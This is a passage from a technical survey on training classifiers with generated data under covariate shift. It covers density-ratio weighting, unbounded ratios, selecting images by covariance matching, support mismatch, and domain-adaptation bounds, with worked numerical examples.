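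Resmini, Lomurno and colleagues (2025), in *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset*, report a much larger effect for pictures of 37 cat and dog breeds. A classifier trained on generated pictures with the requested labels identified the breed of about 3% of real pets correctly, no better than guessing. With soft labels from a classifier trained on real pictures, accuracy was about 80%, so the generated pictures must have contained plenty of useful information. But the generated set had only about 17 pictures per breed, and soft labels also show which breeds resemble each other, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from correcting wrong labels.

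An annotator can also introduce its own errors. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) tested this on existing datasets by replacing only the labels, which leaves P(x) unchanged. On one dataset of e-commerce texts, a classifier trained on labels from a 3-billion-parameter language model was 66.05% accurate, compared with 96.26% for one trained on the correct labels. Adding more examples helped less than with correct labels, and on two other datasets the classifiers failed systematically on the rare cases.

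Comparisons between real and generated data are fairer if the same annotator labels both. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained models to locate objects in pictures, using SAM3, a model that outlines objects, to mark the positions in both generated pictures and real ImageNet photographs. The detector trained on real photographs had an average precision of 20.2, compared with 11.9 for pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 6.5 for Flux-dev (2024). A difference in labelling method cannot explain that gap, though SAM3 may have been more accurate on one kind of picture than on another.

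### When the shift is strictly covariate

The labels requested from a generator keep their meaning if the input practically determines the label in real data and every generated sample stays within its class. The generator can then leave out whole breeds of dog, or draw too many dogs, without changing P(y | x). The more unevenly it loses samples across classes, the closer to certain the label must be. For example, if 999 in 1,000 real images with a certain shape show dogs and the other shows a cat, a generator that makes those dogs a thousand times rarer but keeps the cats as common as before will produce cats in about half of its images with that shape.

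Mode collapse can easily meet this condition, because the neglected groups often clearly belong to their class. Boundary distortion is less certain to meet it, because it removes inputs from the outer parts of a class, where classes are hard to tell apart and requested labels are most likely to change their meaning.

When an annotator labels the generated data, strict covariate shift holds if the annotator follows the labelling rule of the real data, as Odunlami and colleagues assume. An annotator that gives only its top answer departs slightly from that rule. If nine in ten of the dim shapes are dogs, it labels them all "dog", which raises the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 1 but doesn't change the most likely label.

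Outside image classification, the assumption can fail for reasons unrelated to overlap. Some companies use language models to simulate survey respondents, with a demographic profile as x and the answer as y. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a comparison of simulated answers with real ones from the American National Election Studies. 48% of the regression coefficients estimated from the simulated answers differed significantly from those estimated from the real answers, and about a third of those that differed had the opposite sign. Choosing a more representative set of profiles would correct P(x), but the simulated answers would still be wrong.

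Checks on inputs alone cannot detect wrong labels. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) shows this with three generators that produce inputs in the same way. One labels them correctly, one shuffles the labels among the inputs, and one reverses the label rule for about a tenth of the inputs. Any measure of diversity or realism that ignores labels must give all three the same score.

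## Errors when real inputs are covered but in the wrong proportions

A generator can produce every kind of real input, with labels that keep their meaning, and still mislead a model by producing those inputs in the wrong proportions. In that case the density ratio w(x) = P_T(x) / P_G(x) is finite for every real input, and it turns an average over generated data into an average over real data:

R_T(f) = E_T[L(y, f(x))] = E_G[w(x) · L(y, f(x))]

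The two sides are equal because each input contributes its average loss times P_T(x) to the real risk, and P_T(x) equals w(x) · P_G(x). For the dogs at the pet door, the weighted sum is 0.85 × 0.59 × 2% + 0.14 × 2.1 × 5% + 0.01 × 20 × 40%, which comes to 10.5%, the real error rate.

If the ratio never exceeds some number B, the real risk is at most B times the generated risk. For the dogs, this limit is 20 × 2.8%, or 56%, which is valid but well above the real risk. *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* gives guarantees for finite samples when the ratio is bounded in this way. No such limit exists for inputs that the generator never produces.

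Ordinary training omits the weights and minimizes the risk on generated data. A model too simple to express the true rule then fits the most frequent generated inputs at the expense of rarer ones, and this bias remains however many samples it is trained on. A model that can express the true rule avoids this bias, but it has few examples of rare inputs to learn from, so its random errors on them are larger. This extra variance shrinks as the generated set grows.

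### A straight line fitted to a curve

Let x take the values 0, 1 and 2, and let y = x². The three values are equally common in the real data, but the generator produces 0 and 1 with probability 0.49 each and 2 with probability 0.02. No straight line passes through all three points. Least squares picks the line with the smallest average squared error on the training data.

| Training data | Fitted line | Error on generated data | Error on real data |
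|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | −0.07 + 1.20x | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Real, or generated with the right weights | −0.33 + 2x | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The line fitted to generated data predicts 2.34 at x = 2, where the right answer is 4, and that input accounts for 99% of the line's error on real data. More generated samples do not help, because this line is already the best one for the generated proportions. Weighting the samples by the density ratio, which is 0.68 for the values 0 and 1 and 16.7 for the value 2, gives each value one third of the total weight, so least squares finds the same line as it would on real data.

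The line that fits real data better looks four times worse on generated data, so a company that compared the two lines on held-out generated examples would choose the wrong one. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a remedy, importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies each held-out error by its density ratio.

Shimodaira (2000) developed the theory behind these weights in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, with sample surveys and designed experiments in mind. He showed that the density ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified and the sample is very large, and that weighting all examples equally is best when the model is correctly specified. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between these two.

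### When the model can express the rule

A quadratic, a + bx + cx², can pass through all three points. With exact labels, one example of each value is enough to determine it, so weights and proportions don't matter once all three values have appeared. The proportions still affect how soon that happens. A hundred generated examples have a 13% chance of containing no 2, in which case infinitely many quadratics fit them.

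Noise in the labels makes the harm easier to measure. If each y includes random noise with variance σ², the quadratic passes through the average y at each value of x. The average at x = 2 comes from only about 0.02n of the n examples. Over the real distribution, the model's excess risk (the risk beyond that of the true rule) is about 18σ²/n, compared with 3σ²/n for a model trained on n real examples. The company would therefore need about six times as much generated data as real data to reach the same excess risk. Weighting the examples would not change the fit, because the quadratic passes through the same three averages whatever the weights are.

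Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this result. They study maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training labels most probable, without any weights. When the model is correctly specified and the sample is large enough, its excess risk on real data is at most of the order of

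Tr(I_T · I_G⁻¹) / n

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here I_T and I_G are the Fisher information matrices for real and generated inputs, which measure how tightly such inputs pin down each parameter. Tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For the quadratic, the trace is 18 with generated training data and 3 with real data.

Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method, weighted or not, can improve on unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Shimodaira had proved it optimal only for very large samples and only compared with other weightings. Unlike Ge and colleagues' guarantee for weighted training, their result for unweighted training doesn't require a bounded density ratio.

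The shift still increases error. In one of their examples, the model is a logistic regression with d inputs, and the real inputs differ from the training inputs by a distance r in a direction that has no effect on the label. The excess risk is then proportional to (d + r²)/n, where n is the number of training examples. A larger shift requires more examples to reach the same excess risk, because the model has to learn from them that the direction is irrelevant.

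For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues show that unweighted training can converge to the wrong answer where weighted training converges to the right one, as with the straight line. They argue that modern models are expressive enough for the correctly specified case to be close to practice. That may be too optimistic, because their proofs assume a loss with a single minimum and a sample that is large relative to the number of parameters, and large neural networks usually have neither. Ge and colleagues also cite earlier work on kernel regression, a flexible method without a fixed number of parameters, in which unweighted training was provably worse than the best alternative.

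### What a narrow direction costs

Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, give an exact formula for linear regression, where y is a weighted sum of p input features plus noise with variance σ². The covariance matrices Σ_T and Σ_G record how much the features vary, separately and together, in real and generated data. For a model trained on n generated examples alone, with both distributions centred on zero and n larger than p, the excess risk on real data approaches

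σ²/(n − p) · Tr(Σ_T Σ_G⁻¹)

as n and p grow in proportion. If the features vary independently, the trace is the sum of each feature's real variance divided by its generated variance. The table shows what this means for 100 features, 1,000 generated examples and a noise variance of 1.

| Generated data compared with real data | Trace | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same variances | 100 | 0.11 |
| Ten variances a hundred times smaller | 1,090 | 1.21 |
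| All variances halved | 200 | 0.22 |
| All variances doubled | 50 | 0.06 |

Ten badly narrowed features do far more harm than a hundred mildly narrowed ones. When an input hardly varies in the training data, noise in y hides its effect, and the model estimates its coefficient badly. Real inputs vary much more in that direction, so the error in the coefficient leads to large errors in prediction. Bringing the excess risk back from 1.21 to 0.11 would take about 9,900 generated examples instead of 1,000. The GAN that Santurkar and colleagues trained on a 75-dimensional Gaussian had this kind of defect.

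The last row implies that generated data with more variety than real data would be better than real data. This is right for a correctly specified linear model, because widely spread inputs give a more precise estimate of the slope. It wouldn't hold for the straight line fitted to a curve, where extra examples at extreme values would pull the line away from the common examples.

If the distributions are not centred on zero, the formula gains a term that depends on the directions of their means. For example, if the variances match and both means are 20 from zero, the term is zero when the means point in the same direction, but when they are at right angles it adds 400 to the trace and the excess risk rises from 0.11 to 0.56. So for a model trained only on generated data, a generator centred in the wrong place can do as much harm as one that is too narrow.

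### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

Weighting requires the density ratio, which the company doesn't know. Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, estimate it by training a classifier to tell real inputs from generated ones. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that x is real, then

w(x) = γ · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

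where γ is the number of generated training examples divided by the number of real ones. The formula is exact for a perfect classifier. The method needs real inputs but not their labels.

Small errors in c(x) matter most where the ratio is large. With equal numbers of real and generated pictures, a perfect classifier would give a picture of a dog seen from behind a 0.952 probability of being real, which corresponds to the correct ratio of 20. An output of 0.93 would give a ratio of 13, and an output of 0.97 would give 32. For a frontal view, the correct probability is 0.37, and an error of 0.02 in either direction would give a ratio of 0.54 or 0.64.

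Grover and colleagues warn that image artefacts can make the classifier very confident that some pictures are generated, which gives those pictures tiny weights and makes the weights more uneven overall. A large weight may then mean only that a picture has few visible artefacts, not that it shows a neglected view.

Despite these difficulties, they obtained a modest gain on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. They added images from a GAN to the real training data, and weighting those images raised the classifier's accuracy from 66.03% to 68.18%.

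Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, give what they describe as the first full guarantees for ratios estimated by logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Their method estimates the average over real inputs of a bounded quantity, such as a model's error rate. It discards every training example whose estimated ratio exceeds a threshold B, and it requires that few real inputs have ratios near or above B. Given a good enough estimate of the ratio, the number of labelled examples needed for an accuracy of ε grows as B²/ε², so doubling B quadruples the number needed.

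### Why large weights are unstable

Weighting can give unstable results even when the weights are known exactly. Among 1,000 generated images of dogs, about ten show a dog facing away from the camera. With a weight of 20 each, these images carry a fifth of the total weight. If chance produced seven or thirteen instead, the weighted average would change substantially.

The usual measure of this problem is the second moment of the weights, E_G[w²]. Dividing the number of examples by this second moment gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative. For the dogs, the second moment is 4.9, so 1,000 generated pictures are about as informative as 200 equally weighted ones.

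When generated data follow a narrowed version of a continuous distribution, the second moment of the density ratio can be infinite. This happens if the real and generated data follow Gaussians with the same mean but the generated data have half the variance or less, because the ratio then rises too steeply in the tails. In the idealized Gaussian case, classifier-free guidance with a scale of 2 would already narrow the data this much. Unweighted linear regression would need only about twice as much data in the same situation, provided the model is correctly specified.

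Mild narrowing can also greatly reduce the effective sample size under weighting when it affects many features. If each of 100 independent Gaussian features loses a fifth of its variance, the second moment of the weights is only about 1.0328 per feature, but about 25 across all 100 features (1.0328 to the hundredth power). Weighting would then reduce 1,000 examples to an effective 40. According to the formula of Rezaei and colleagues, the same narrowing increases the excess risk of unweighted linear regression by only a quarter.

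The same multiplication affects sequences such as text. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, point out that the ratio for a whole sequence is the product of the ratios at each step. If the steps are independent and alike, the second moment of the sequence's ratio grows exponentially with length. A second moment of only 1.1 per token would become almost 14,000 for a text of 100 tokens.

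A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which pulls extreme weights towards 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that a larger λ corrects more of the bias but makes the fit less stable by increasing its variance. The table applies this method to the straight line from the earlier example.

| Exponent λ | Error on real data with unlimited samples | Effective share of the sample |
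|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 0.93 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 79% |
| 1 (full weights) | 0.22 | 17% |

Halfway weighting removes three-quarters of the avoidable error but reduces the effective sample size by a fifth. Shimodaira described this intermediate case for samples of moderate size.

### Recent work on unbounded ratios

Much of the older theory assumes that the density ratio has an upper limit or that the user knows it exactly. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, drop both assumptions. They first estimate a relative density ratio, which compares the real distribution with a mixture of real and generated data:

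φ(x) = w(x) / [α · w(x) + (1 − α)]

where α is the share of real data in the mixture. This quantity never exceeds 1/α, so it is easier to estimate. They then cap the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary density ratio.

The cap is essential because, with α = ½, the relative ratio is twice the probability c(x) that an ideal real-or-generated classifier would give, and converting it back without a cap would magnify small errors as before. With the cap, Liu and colleagues prove near-optimal rates of learning over a range of conditions, if enough unlabelled inputs are available. But they assume that the weights have a finite moment of some order above the second, and a Gaussian generator with half the real variance doesn't satisfy this. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) also uses capping, and notes that a popular least-squares estimate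 of the ratio varies greatly from sample to sample when the weights are unbounded.

Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) show in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* that a flexible model trained without weights also does well on the test distribution if very large ratios are rare enough. In their simulations, the unweighted model sometimes beat weighted models, even ones that used the true ratio. One sufficient condition is that the probability of exceeding a given ratio falls at least exponentially as that ratio increases. A Gaussian generator that is too narrow by any amount violates this condition, although the paper also gives results under weaker assumptions.

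Another approach is to compute the weights from fewer features. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, observe that the ratio depends on shifts in every feature, including those unrelated to the label. They first train a network to compress p inputs into d features that still predict the label, then estimate the ratio from those features alone. This improves their upper bound on excess risk from about n^(−β/(2β+p)) to n^(−β/(2β+d)), where β measures how smooth the relevant functions are. With β = 2, 100 inputs and 5 features, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data, compared with 2⁵² times without compression.

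On six datasets, their method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. The gain depends on a compression that keeps everything relevant to the label, and the network learns that compression from the shifted training data. If that data contains few dogs seen from behind, the network could discard the features that identify them.

### Weights in neural networks

Weights that help when fitting a straight line may do little when training a neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested weighting across several architectures, tasks and datasets. The weights clearly affected the networks early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. For most weightings between 256:1 and 1:256, the final network was indistinguishable from one trained without weights.

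Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The effect of importance weights fades when the network can classify every training example correctly. The loss on each example then approaches zero, and multiplying a loss near zero by 20 still leaves it near zero. The weights had little effect on the quadratic in the earlier example for a similar reason, since it could fit every value of x at once.

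Regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, can restore some of the effect of weighting. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small, did this, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the effect of weights vanished in expressive networks, and that weighting corrected class imbalance better in traditional models.

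The shift can still cause errors after the effect of the weights fades. A network can correctly classify all ten rear views of dogs in its training set and still fail on new ones, because ten pictures contain too little information about how dogs look from behind. Choosing different pictures can add that information, which changing the weights on the same ten cannot do.

### Choosing generated images by their covariance

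Rezaei and colleagues use their theory to choose which generated images to add to a small real training set. When the linear model trains on a mixture of real and generated data, with more examples of each than there are features, the difference between their means no longer affects the excess risk, and only their covariances matter. This is because the real examples all share the real mean, so together they determine the model's predictions in the direction of that mean very precisely, wherever the generated examples are centred. The result also holds when the features outnumber the examples, under some further assumptions.

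They then ask which generated covariance is best. Widening the distribution in every direction always lowers the risk in this model, so they fix the total of the generated variances, each measured relative to its real counterpart. Under this constraint, the best generated covariance is proportional to the real one. The proof ignores interactions between classes, so experiments are needed to test whether the result applies to image classifiers.

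Their selection method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the generated image that brings the set's covariance closest to that of the real images. It compares images by their features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, after reducing them to 32 dimensions. The main experiments used 200 real images from each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each method chose 800 more from a pool of 10,000 generated images.

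Rezaei and colleagues tested three pools of generated images. One came from a GAN, StyleGAN2-Ada, with strong truncation, which reduced the variety of its images. Another combined the output of three text-to-image models. The third contained 2,000 varied GAN images and 8,000 images from two collapsed generators, each of which produced only one picture per class. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 classifier trained from scratch and tested on real photographs, averaged over ten runs.

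| Images added to the 200 real ones | Truncated GAN | Text-to-image models | Mostly collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Random choice | 49.4% | 51.3% | 50.3% |
| Closest to the class name | 50.9% | 51.2% | 42.9% |
| Closest to the average real image | 50.0% | 53.5% | 45.3% |
| One from each of 800 clusters (K-means) | 50.7% | 51.6% | 60.2% |
| From clusters near real images (DS3) | 52.8% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
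| Covariance matching | 54.0% | 54.5% | 59.0% |
| 800 more real images | 61.1% | 61.1% | 61.1% |

The benefit of variety was clearest with the mostly collapsed pool. Choosing the images closest to the class name filled the training set with near-copies and was worse than adding no images. K-means and covariance matching avoided most of the near-copies and came within about two points of the result with real images.

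In the other two pools, covariance matching beat DS3 by less than the variation between runs, typically about two points. The advantage was clearer for the truncated GAN when the classifier also learned from the outputs of a larger network trained on all of CIFAR-10 (59.8% against 58.3%). Covariance matching also came first with two transformer models, ViT and Swin-T, though by only 0.2 and 0.1 points when they trained from scratch.

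On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, covariance matching and DS3 both scored 57.5% when the generated images came from a truncated GAN. When the images came from text-to-image models, covariance matching scored 53.1%, slightly below the 54.0% from choosing the images closest to the average real image. On RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells, covariance matching scored 90.0%, compared with 89.7% for DS3 and 86.8% with no generated images. Overall, it equaled or slightly beat the best alternative in most tests, and no other method was as consistent across the three CIFAR-10 pools.

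These gains may not come only from better variety. In another test, Rezaei and colleagues mixed 1,000 real photographs per class with 4,000 images from Stable Diffusion, and covariance matching picked a larger share of the real ones than any other method. Real photographs differ from generated ones in fidelity as well as variety, so the method may also be filtering out unrealistic images.

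## Errors when some real inputs are never generated

Weighting cannot correct for a kind of input that the generator never produces, because there is no generated example to weight. If m is the share of real inputs that the generator never produces, the real risk is

R_T(f) = E_G[w(x) · L(y, f(x))] + m · R_U(f)

where R_U(f) is the classifier's average loss on those uncovered inputs. Weighted training minimizes only the first term. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted average is then below the real risk for every classifier, provided the loss is always positive. The second term depends on how the classifier extrapolates.

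They illustrate this with four squares in a two-by-two grid. Each square is filled with points of one colour, and a classifier must predict a point's colour from its position. The training points come only from the two left-hand squares, red at the top and blue at the bottom. In one version of the task, each right-hand square has the same colour as the square to its left, and in the other the right-hand colours are swapped. Both versions satisfy covariate shift, since within each version every position has only one colour. The correct weight is ½ for every training point in both versions, so weighting makes no difference. With 200 training points, a weighted network did very well in the first version but no better than guessing in the second, where extending the boundary to the right gives the wrong answer throughout the right-hand squares.

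### How much error the uncovered inputs can add

Even if a model gets every uncovered input wrong, those mistakes can add at most m, the uncovered share of real inputs, to its overall error rate. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, use this limit for the part of their error bound that they cannot estimate.

At the pet door, rear views are 20% of dogs and therefore 10% of all animals. If the generator never produced them and the classifier called every one a cat, these mistakes would contribute 10 percentage points to the error rate. If a classifier trained on real data would get 5% of rear views wrong, the increase over that classifier would be 9.5 points.

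The limit helps to judge whether missing inputs can explain a loss of accuracy. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, stronger guidance lowered accuracy on real photographs by up to 21 percentage points. If mistakes on uncovered inputs caused the whole drop, the images generated with the strongest guidance must fail to cover at least 21% of real photographs.

However, small losses in each feature can add up. Suppose real inputs have 100 independent Gaussian features and the generator never goes beyond three standard deviations from the mean in any of them. It loses only 0.27% of the real distribution in each feature, but 24% of real inputs fall outside its range in at least one. With a cutoff at two standard deviations, 99% do. The limit then rules out very little, although many of those inputs may be close enough to generated ones for a classifier to handle them.

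The limit also leaves out indirect harm. Training on pictures of dogs from behind might have helped a network recognize dogs from the side, so their absence could cause mistakes on covered inputs too. The limit applies only to error rates, and under squared error a single uncovered input can add any amount to the risk.

In practice, inputs that are almost never generated cause the same problem as those never generated. If one generated picture in a million shows a dog from behind, a training set of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The density ratio for such pictures is finite, but the classifier then has no examples of them to learn from.

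### Full, partial and no coverage

Odunlami and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Case | Meaning | At the pet door |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely continuous | Any set of inputs with positive real probability also has positive generated probability | The generator draws every view, some of them rarely |
| Mixed | The generator covers part of the real distribution and misses the rest | It never draws dogs from behind |
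| Singular | Some set of inputs contains all the real data and none of the generated data | Every generated picture has a faint texture that no photograph has |

In the absolutely continuous case, learning rates carry over from real to generated training data. The paper bounds the excess error over the best possible classifier. When training and test data have the same distribution, the bound is proportional to

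√(a + c/√n)

where n is the number of examples, a measures how far the model class is from the true rule, and c depends mainly on the complexity of the class. If a is zero, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4). If the density ratio never exceeds B, the proof gives the same expression multiplied by √B, about 4.5 for a ratio of 20. If only the second moment of the ratio is finite, the rate slows to n^(−1/8). Halving the bound then takes 256 times as many examples, compared with 16 times for a bounded ratio. These are upper limits, and real errors may fall faster.

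To test this case, Odunlami and colleagues drew generated points evenly from a disk and real points from a ring inside it. They trained small networks on each kind of data, with 100 runs per kind, and tested them on the ring. The median error fell at a similar rate for both, though slightly faster with real data. With few training points, the networks trained on generated data varied much more from run to run, because sometimes hardly any points landed on the ring. The researchers therefore recommend using far more generated examples than one would use real ones. But the generator was too broad, which is the opposite of diversity loss, so the result is weak evidence about generators that are too narrow.

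### A classifier that fails only on real data

In the other two cases, a classifier could follow the best rule on covered inputs and reverse it on uncovered ones. At the pet door, it would recognize dogs from the front and side but mistake every dog seen from behind for a cat. Odunlami and colleagues prove that if the model class contains a close approximation to this classifier, the approximation is near optimal on generated data and near the worst possible on the uncovered part of the real data. In the singular case, if each input fully determines its label, the approximation's error rate can approach 0% on generated data and 100% on real data.

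This can happen even when the generated data look very similar to the real data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Suppose the real inputs are 0, 0.002, 0.004 and so on, and the generated inputs are 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on. Moving each point by 0.001 turns one set into the other, so the distance is tiny, yet the sets have no point in common. A flexible enough classifier could be right on every generated point and wrong on every real one.

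*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses interleaved points like these with a classifier that is just a single threshold. In this example the true label alternates, with 1 for every real point and 0 for every generated one. The best threshold for the generated data is then wrong on nearly all the real data. So when real and generated inputs are close together, total failure requires either the classifier or the true rule to change abruptly between neighbouring points.

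### What smoothness restores

A function is Lipschitz with constant K if its values at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between those inputs. Odunlami and colleagues assume that the classifier's log-odds f(x) are Lipschitz with constant K_f and that the true log-odds f*(x) are Lipschitz with constant K*. They also assume that no input determines its label with certainty, which keeps the true log-odds finite.

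The classifier's answer changes only where f(x) crosses zero. Around each generated input x′ that the classifier labels as the best rule would, neither function can reach zero within the distance

r(x′) = min{ |f(x′)| / K_f , |f*(x′)| / K* }

The classifier must therefore agree with the best rule everywhere within that distance. For example, if the classifier's log-odds are 3 (95% confidence) with K_f = 2, and the true log-odds are 4 with K* = 4, the radius is 1, the smaller of 3/2 and 4/4. The excess error on real data is at most the probability that a real input lies outside all of these balls.

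This guarantee can hold even in the singular case. In one of their tests, generated inputs filled a disk of radius 1, and real inputs filled the ring around it, out to radius 1.1. Every real input was within 0.1 of a generated one, so an accurate, confident and smooth classifier could fail only near the boundary between the classes. The log-odds there are close to zero and the balls are small, so the guarantee is weakest for the same inputs that boundary distortion removes.

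With smoothness, a small Wasserstein distance becomes useful again, and a second version of the bound adds a term proportional to that distance inside the square root. But forcing a network to be smoother can prevent it from expressing the true rule, which increases a. For ordinary deep networks, K_f may be so large that the balls contain hardly any real images. Nobody knows K* for photographs.

### The results of 2010

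Two older results explain why some assumption of this kind is necessary. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, published in a 2010 journal issue, prove a bound that became standard. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is

R_T(f) ≤ R_G(f) + ½ · d + λ

The quantity λ is the lowest sum of errors on real and generated data that any single classifier in the class achieves. The divergence d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on real data and how often they disagree on generated data.

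For the interleaved points, the bound gives no useful guarantee with either kind of classifier. With thresholds and alternating labels, d is small but λ is nearly 1. With a class flexible enough to label every point independently, λ is zero, but two of its classifiers can disagree on every real point while agreeing on every generated one, so half of d is 1.

Half of d equals 2a − 1, where a is now the accuracy of the best discriminator that labels an input "real" or "generated" according to whether two classifiers from the class disagree on it. If the discriminator is right half the time, d is zero. At 99% accuracy, half of d is 0.98, and the bound allows almost any error on real data.

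The impossibility theorems show that neither covariate shift with a small λ nor covariate shift with a small d guarantees success for a learner that has labelled generated inputs and unlabelled real ones. The proofs construct two label rules that agree on all generated data and disagree on nearly all the real data that matter. The learner receives the same information under both rules, so any classifier it chooses has error rates under the two rules that add up to 1. For any learning method, the error is therefore at least 50% with probability at least one half under at least one of the rules. Odunlami and colleagues instead fix the true rule and show that a bad classifier exists.

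A few labelled real examples can show a model how to handle inputs that are missing from its training data. Fang and colleagues propose a method that identifies real examples outside the range of the training data and adds them directly to training, while using weights for the rest. In one test, a network learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even from a main training set containing only the digits 0 to 3, plus two examples of each digit from 0 to 9. The method generally did better than weighting alone, because the extra examples contained the only evidence about the digits 4 to 9.

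### What ordinary training does

Odunlami and colleagues tested ordinary training by starting with identical real and generated distributions and gradually moving the generated one away. The direction of the shift mattered at least as much as its size. When they moved the generated distribution across the boundary between the classes, the error rose steeply from the best possible level to that of random guessing, because one class disappeared from the training data. At a shift of about 0.225, some runs were still near optimal while others were no better than chance. When they moved it along the boundary, both classes remained, and the median error stayed well below chance even after the distributions no longer overlapped, though results still varied widely between runs.

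They then generated 32,200 images to test these ideas on realistic data. They took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, had a vision-language model caption each one, and used the captions as prompts. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each produced 10,400 images. HunyuanImage 3.0 was slower, so it produced only 1,000.

To show that a bad classifier exists for such data, the researchers trained one on generated images with correct labels and real photographs with inverted labels. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on generated images but reached 99.25% on real ones. It would have looked excellent in a test on generated images alone. But the network was taught the wrong answers for real photographs, so the experiment shows only that such a classifier exists. Odunlami and colleagues say that normal training would almost certainly never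 produce it.

Ordinary networks behaved much better. The researchers trained 90 architectures from 14 families, including convolutional networks and transformers, on generated images alone. For each generator, networks with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on real ones. The squared correlation (r²) was as high as 0.92 for Qwen-Image, so a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation between networks in error on real images.

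This correlation makes generated test images somewhat useful for comparing architectures, but it doesn't show that the two error rates are equal. If every network's error rate were 20 percentage points higher on real images, r² would still be 1. The 90 networks ranged from simple multilayer perceptrons to much more suitable designs. A weak design will usually do badly on both kinds of image, so the correlation might be lower among strong networks alone.

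### Missing content or fingerprints

Odunlami and colleagues also trained a discriminator to tell the real images from the generated ones, using V-JEPA, a vision model whose training data did not include ImageNet. The discriminator separated them almost perfectly. Two distributions are singular exactly when some rule separates them without error, so the researchers take this result as evidence that the real and generated images have mostly separate supports. The inverted-label experiment adds little independent evidence, because a network that can classify the animals and recognize photographs can get the same result by reversing its answer whenever it recognizes a photograph.

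Near-perfect separation could mean that the generators omit many kinds of real picture or, as Sajjadi and colleagues warned, only that they leave a slight trace on every image. The captions give each photograph generated counterparts with roughly the same content, which makes the first explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A caption might mention a bear in a river without giving the angle of the bear's head, and the generator could produce a typical angle every time.

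Research on detecting generated images supports the second explanation. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested detectors on photographs in which a generator had filled in only one region. The detectors failed to locate that region. They relied on traces left across the whole image by the autoencoder, the component that converts a generator's compressed representation into pixels. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) describes such traces as a fingerprint that comes from the generator's weights and sampling procedure and is weakened by resizing and compression.

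Differences in file handling can have the same effect. Yan et al. (2026), in *LoRC*, note that detectors can use file format, resolution and compression, even when these are unrelated to how an image was made. Odunlami and colleagues do not report matching file formats or compression between the real and generated images, so their discriminator may have used such clues.

Content may still play a part. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) found that detectors built on large pretrained vision models tend to organize images by what they depict, and *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors mix content with fingerprints in a single representation. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a discriminator used content or fingerprints. Accuracy also depends on the discriminator and the data. A standard ResNet-50 network scored only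 0.80 in *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Image Detection* (2026), which also matched real and generated images by caption.

The two explanations have different consequences for a classifier trained on generated data. If every generated image has a fingerprint, m is 1 and the limit on added error is useless. Yet a classifier that ignores the fingerprint may still work well on real photographs, which would fit the results for the 90 ordinary networks. If whole views or poses are missing, ignoring the fingerprint won't help. The limit is informative about diversity loss only if m counts just the real images whose content is missing from the generated data.

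One could separate the explanations by passing the real photographs through the generator's own autoencoder, which adds much of the fingerprint but largely preserves the content. If a discriminator could still tell these reconstructions from generated images with the same file format and compression, missing content would become a more plausible explanation.

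## The 2018 experiments that used classifiers to measure the shift

The covariate-shift account began with experiments that Santurkar and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. They measured a generator's diversity mainly by training classifiers on its output. The GANs they tested date from 2015 to 2017, and the images were 64 by 64 pixels, so the results are for generators that few people would use today.

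### A round Gaussian

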